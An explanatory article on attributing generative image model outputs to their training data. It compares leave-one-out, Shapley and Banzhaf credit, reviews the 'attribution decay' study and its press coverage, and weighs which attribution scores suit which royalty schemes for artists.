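Leave-one-out effects can be misleading about who contributed, even when every effect is measured perfectly. Suppose a model can generate a certain picture if its training set contains at least one of two identical paintings. Write $v(S)=1$ if the training set $S$ contains a copy and $v(S)=0$ if it doesn't. When $S$ contains both copies, removing either one leaves $v$ at 1, so each painting has a leave-one-out effect of 0, even though removing both lowers $v$ to 0.

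The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint gain, treats the copies differently. It considers adding the items to the training set one at a time in a random order, and credits each item with the change when it arrives. Whichever copy comes first gets a credit of 1, and the other gets 0. Each copy comes first in half of the orders, so each has a Shapley value of 1/2. For $n$ items, the general formula is

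$$\phi_i=\frac1n\sum_{S\not\ni i}\binom{n-1}{|S|}^{-1}\left[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\right],$$

where the sum runs over all sets that don't contain item $i$.

Ghorbani and Zou (2019), in *What is your data worth?*, proposed this rule for training data. They require that data with no effect in any combination get zero credit, that interchangeable data get equal credit, and that credits for separate outputs add up. Leave-one-out effects also meet these conditions, but they fail a further one, efficiency, which requires the credits to add up to the whole gain. In the example, the leave-one-out effects add up to 0 and the Shapley values to 1.

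*Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (Heidari, Arefin and colleagues, 2026) shows that both measures come from the same curve. Let $g_i(t)$ be the average effect of adding item $i$ to a training set that contains each of the other items with probability $t$. The leave-one-out effect is $g_i(1)$, and the Shapley value is the average of $g_i(t)$ over $t$ from 0 to 1. The value at $t=\frac12$, known as the Banzhaf value, is the closest to what the LDS measures, because the benchmark trains models on random halves of the dataset.

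With $m$ identical copies, adding one makes a difference only if the other $m-1$ are all missing, so $g_i(t)=(1-t)^{m-1}$. The values for each copy are:

| Number of copies | Leave-one-out | Random halves (Banzhaf) | Shapley |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 3 | 0 | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| 10 | 0 | 1/512 | 1/10 |

With two copies of an example, training on random halves of the dataset still reveals their influence. With ten, almost every half contains at least one copy, so the LDS also has almost no effect to measure. In *When Does Data Value Reduce to Class Balance?*, Bai and Zhi (2026) prove the same pattern for groups of interchangeable examples: every leave-one-out effect is exactly zero, while the Shapley value divides a group's value equally among its members.

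Dividing value equally among duplicates can be unfair if one was copied from another. *Towards Data Valuation via Asymmetric Data Shapley* (2024) describes a data packager who duplicates artists' works, adds nothing, and collects half of their value. By the same rule, someone who registered nine copies of a painting under different names would get nine tenths of its value, leaving the painter one tenth. The paper proposes a version of the Shapley value that accounts for which data came from which.

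Correct Shapley values can also be useless for predicting the result of training on a particular dataset. Heidari and colleagues give an example with four groups of data, which we can picture as two collections of cat photographs and two of watercolours. A model can paint a watercolour cat only if it has trained on at least one collection of each kind. Each collection has a Shapley value of 1/4, so the scores for any two add up to 1/2, but only four of the six pairs let the model paint a watercolour cat. Because the prediction is the same for every pair, the LDS is undefined.

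A milder version of the problem appeared when Heidari and colleagues trained small transformers on combinations of eight groups of data. A nonlinear datamodel's direct predictions had a rank correlation of 0.738 with the results, but reducing the datamodel to one score per group and adding up the scores gave a correlation of only 0.386.

### Attribution decay

Real training sets contain many images that overlap without being identical. In August 2026, Zheng Dai and David Gifford of MIT published a study in *Nature Communications* of how the effect of removing an image changes as training sets grow. They had described the basic approach in *Ablation Based Counterfactuals* (2024). According to MIT's *When AI art has no author* (2026), they used a diffusion ensemble, a generator made of many smaller components that each train on a different slice of the data. To remove an image, they switched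 off every component trained on it, without retraining or approximation.

A small hypothetical ensemble with four components and six images shows how this can work. Each image goes to a different pair of components:

| Component | Training images |
|---|---|
| 1 | A, B, C |
| 2 | A, D, E |
| 3 | B, D, F |
| 4 | C, E, F |

Switching off components 1 and 2 removes A's influence. Components 3 and 4 were, between them, trained on all the other images, and A can't have influenced their weights. The counterfactual is exact for this ensemble, but having fewer components could also change the generated image for reasons unrelated to A.

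Dai and Gifford trained 24 ensembles on datasets of 256 to 162,770 images, drawn from seven public collections including CIFAR-10, CelebA and ArtBench. They also trained 24 conventional diffusion models on the same data. The two kinds of model produced images of about the same quality by standard measures. The ensembles did poorly with little data but improved faster than the conventional models as the data increased.

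For each generated picture, the researchers made every alternative version that results from removing one unit of training data. They call the distance from the original to the most different alternative the counterfactual radius. The radius shrank as the training set grew, following an inverse power law, so each tenfold increase in data divided it by roughly the same number. Dai and Gifford call this attribution decay. It appeared whether they compared the pictures by pixels or by meaning, and it also appeared in models that respond to text prompts.

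Paul Melcher, an image technology consultant, gives more details in an analysis for the trade site Kaptur. Six of the ensembles tested the effect of removing all the images of one person, and two tested the effect of removing all the works of one artist. One model, trained on 1,336 artworks, generated a picture whose closest match in the training set was a fifteenth-century painting attributed to Robert Campin or Rogier van der Weyden. Removing everything by Campin changed the picture substantially. With a model trained on 50,000 artworks, removing everything by the painter Thomas Jones left the generated picture essentially unchanged.

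As in the 2024 study, resemblance predicted influence less well as the training sets grew. Melcher reports that the error rate of attributions based on resemblance rose towards 100 per cent.

Dai and Gifford suggest that the decay comes from redundancy: many images share the same useful features, so no single image or artist is essential. This remains a conjecture, but it would explain why an entire artist's work can behave like one of the ten identical copies. If it is correct, removing duplicates from a training set could make outputs easier to attribute.

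### What the headlines left out

The study is titled *Outputs of generative diffusion models are often unattributable*. Semafor's headline, *Gen AI outputs are unattributable, study finds* (2026), omits "often", although the article says "most". Gizmodo's *Artists Want to Prove Their Work Was Stolen by AI* went further, saying that it is impossible to draw a causal link between a work and a generated image, and that removing a work leaves the output the same even if the two look exactly alike.

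The Campin example contradicts this, because the researchers found an artist whose removal changed the picture. Melcher also notes that commercial models still reproduce near-copies of training images at a rate of roughly one in a million, and these copies remain traceable. Such models train on around a billion images, about 6,000 times as many as the largest ensemble, so applying the result to them is an extrapolation.

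Here, "unattributable" means only that no single unit of data makes much difference, and the data as a whole may still have had influence. In an interview reported in *‘Attribution decay’ complicates the picture of AI-generated images, scientists find* (Yavuz, 2026), Dai discusses a hypothetical model trained without any of David Hockney's works. It might still generate something like *A Bigger Splash* from parodies of the painting or glimpses of it in other images. Hockney's design would then have reached the model through other people's files, and deleting his own files would not reveal that.

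### Whether the decay applies to models scored by TRAK

TRAK scores a conventional model, in which every training image affects the same set of weights. Similar image quality doesn't show that training images have the same influence in such a model as in an ensemble. The most direct evidence is a check in which Dai and Gifford trained 1,282 separate models on handwritten digits. The decay appeared there too, so switching off components can't be its only cause, though the check covered only small datasets.

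Mlodozeniec and colleagues found that removing either half of a large training set barely changes a picture's probability, which also points towards decay in conventional models. The influence function contains the factor $1/N$, so going from 256 to 162,770 images would make each predicted effect 636 times smaller if the rest of the formula stayed the same. This can't be the whole explanation, because Dai and Gifford still found decay when they kept the removed fraction of the data constant.

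The removal tests of Journey-TRAK and D-TRAK changed the generated pictures by removing hundreds of training images or more, chosen for each picture. This is consistent with attribution decay, because a picture may stay about the same when any one of those images is removed but change when all of them are.

The size of the removed group also matters. *GUDA* scores whole classes, each a tenth of CIFAR-10, while one artist's work is a far smaller share of a commercial training set.

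TRAK alone would not reveal the decay, because it ranks the training images whether the largest effect is big or negligible. The sizes of the scores help little, since the formula drops some factors and many variants rescale the gradients. To test for decay, researchers could train conventional models on increasingly large datasets, retrain each one without the top-ranked image or artist, and compare the resulting change in the generated picture with the change from a new training seed.

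### Shapley values for contributors

Lin, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *An Efficient Framework for Crediting Data Contributors of Diffusion Models*, give credit to contributors rather than to single images. They also attribute a property of the whole model instead of one picture. Their three experiments were:

| Dataset | Contributors | Property of the model |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-20 | 20 image classes, each standing for one labeller | Inception Score, which is high when generated images fall clearly into varied classes |
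| CelebA-HQ | 50 celebrities | Demographic diversity of the generated faces |
| ArtBench, Post-Impressionism | 258 artists | 90th percentile of an automatic aesthetic score |

Computing exact Shapley values would require a model for every combination of contributors, or over a million models for 20 contributors. Lin, Lu and colleagues instead sample some combinations and fit a regression with one coefficient per contributor. The regression weights combinations by size so that its coefficients estimate the Shapley values, and it constrains the coefficients to add up to the total gain.

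To reduce the computation needed for each sampled model, the method first prunes the original model by deleting its smallest weights, which takes the CIFAR-20 model from 35.7 million weights to 19.8 million. It then fine-tunes the pruned model on all the data to restore its quality. For each combination of data, it briefly fine-tunes a copy of this model instead of training one from scratch. Fine-tuning and measuring one CIFAR-20 model took 18.3 minutes, 5.3 times faster than full retraining. For the fine-tuned Stable Diffusion model used with ArtBench, the method was 18.6 times faster.

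The shortcut may not erase an excluded artist's influence, because the pruned model has already learned from every contributor and the ArtBench experiments fine-tune it for only 200 steps. Lin, Lu and colleagues prove that the error is bounded after enough steps, but only for a convex loss. The LDS results are better evidence for the shortcut, because the benchmark uses models retrained from scratch on random halves of the contributors.

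| LDS | CIFAR-20 | CelebA-HQ | ArtBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRAK, summed | 7.94 | 3.22 | −8.18 |
| D-TRAK, summed | 10.90 | −27.23 | 11.30 |
| Journey-TRAK, summed | −42.92 | −2.88 | −11.41 |
| Leave-one-out, by retraining | 30.66 | −1.22 | 3.74 |
| Best simple measure | 11.31 | 21.70 | 24.85 |
| Shapley, with pruning and fine-tuning | 61.48 | 26.34 | 61.44 |

The best simple measure is CLIP similarity for CIFAR-20, pixel similarity for CelebA-HQ, and, for ArtBench, the average aesthetic score of an artist's own paintings. The Shapley method's lead on CelebA-HQ is small, and the margins of error overlap.

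The comparison shows that adding up loss-based scores is a poor way to credit contributors for properties like quality or diversity, but it isn't a fair test of how well TRAK traces a picture to its training data. The TRAK-style scores estimate effects on the denoising loss, or a substitute for it, averaged over generated images, while the benchmark measures quality or diversity. An artist whose work lowers the loss doesn't necessarily make the pictures more attractive. The Shapley method has an advantage because it uses the target property directly.

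Removing the top 40 per cent of contributors ranked by Shapley value lowered the Inception Score on CIFAR-20 by 23.23 per cent, compared with 17.30 per cent for the leave-one-out ranking. On ArtBench, removing the top 40 per cent of artists (about 100) lowered the aesthetic score by only 1.86 per cent, even though the ranking had an LDS of 61.

### Which score fits which payment

Shapley values can also be used to divide the payment for a single picture. *An Economic Solution to Copyright Challenges of Generative AI* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2024) sets $v(S)$ to the logarithm of the probability that a model trained on the works of the owners in $S$ would generate the picture. Each owner's royalty share is their Shapley value divided by the total, with negative values set to zero. In one experiment, the owners were Van Gogh, Monet, Picasso and Rembrandt, and the starting model had been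 trained on works by the other artists in WikiArt. The largest share generally went to the painter whose style the picture resembled.

For pictures unrelated to any of the four painters, the shares were nearly equal. Wang, Deng and colleagues consider this fair, but it shows a danger of paying by shares. Shares always add up to 1, so each painter would get about a quarter of a fixed royalty even if the four together hardly changed the picture's probability. The total Shapley value would reveal this, because it measures how much more probable the picture is under a model trained on all four painters' work than under one trained on none of it.

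The right score depends on what the payment is for:

| Question | Suitable measure | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Would this picture have been different without my work? | Removal of all the artist's images | Redundant work gets nothing |
| Which training images should someone examine first? | TRAK or a similar ranking | Gives no reliable size of effect |
| How should the owners divide the revenue from one picture? | Shapley values based on the picture's probability | Needs many models, and rewards copying |
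| Who made the model as a whole better? | Shapley values based on quality or diversity | Says nothing about a particular picture |

If a developer paid each artist according to the leave-one-out effect of their work, attribution decay would reduce the payments as the training set grew, even if the artists' work were indispensable as a whole. The developer could then pay less by collecting more overlapping work. Shapley values avoid this because they divide the whole gain among the artists, but with 100,000 interchangeable artists, each would receive only a hundred-thousandth of it.
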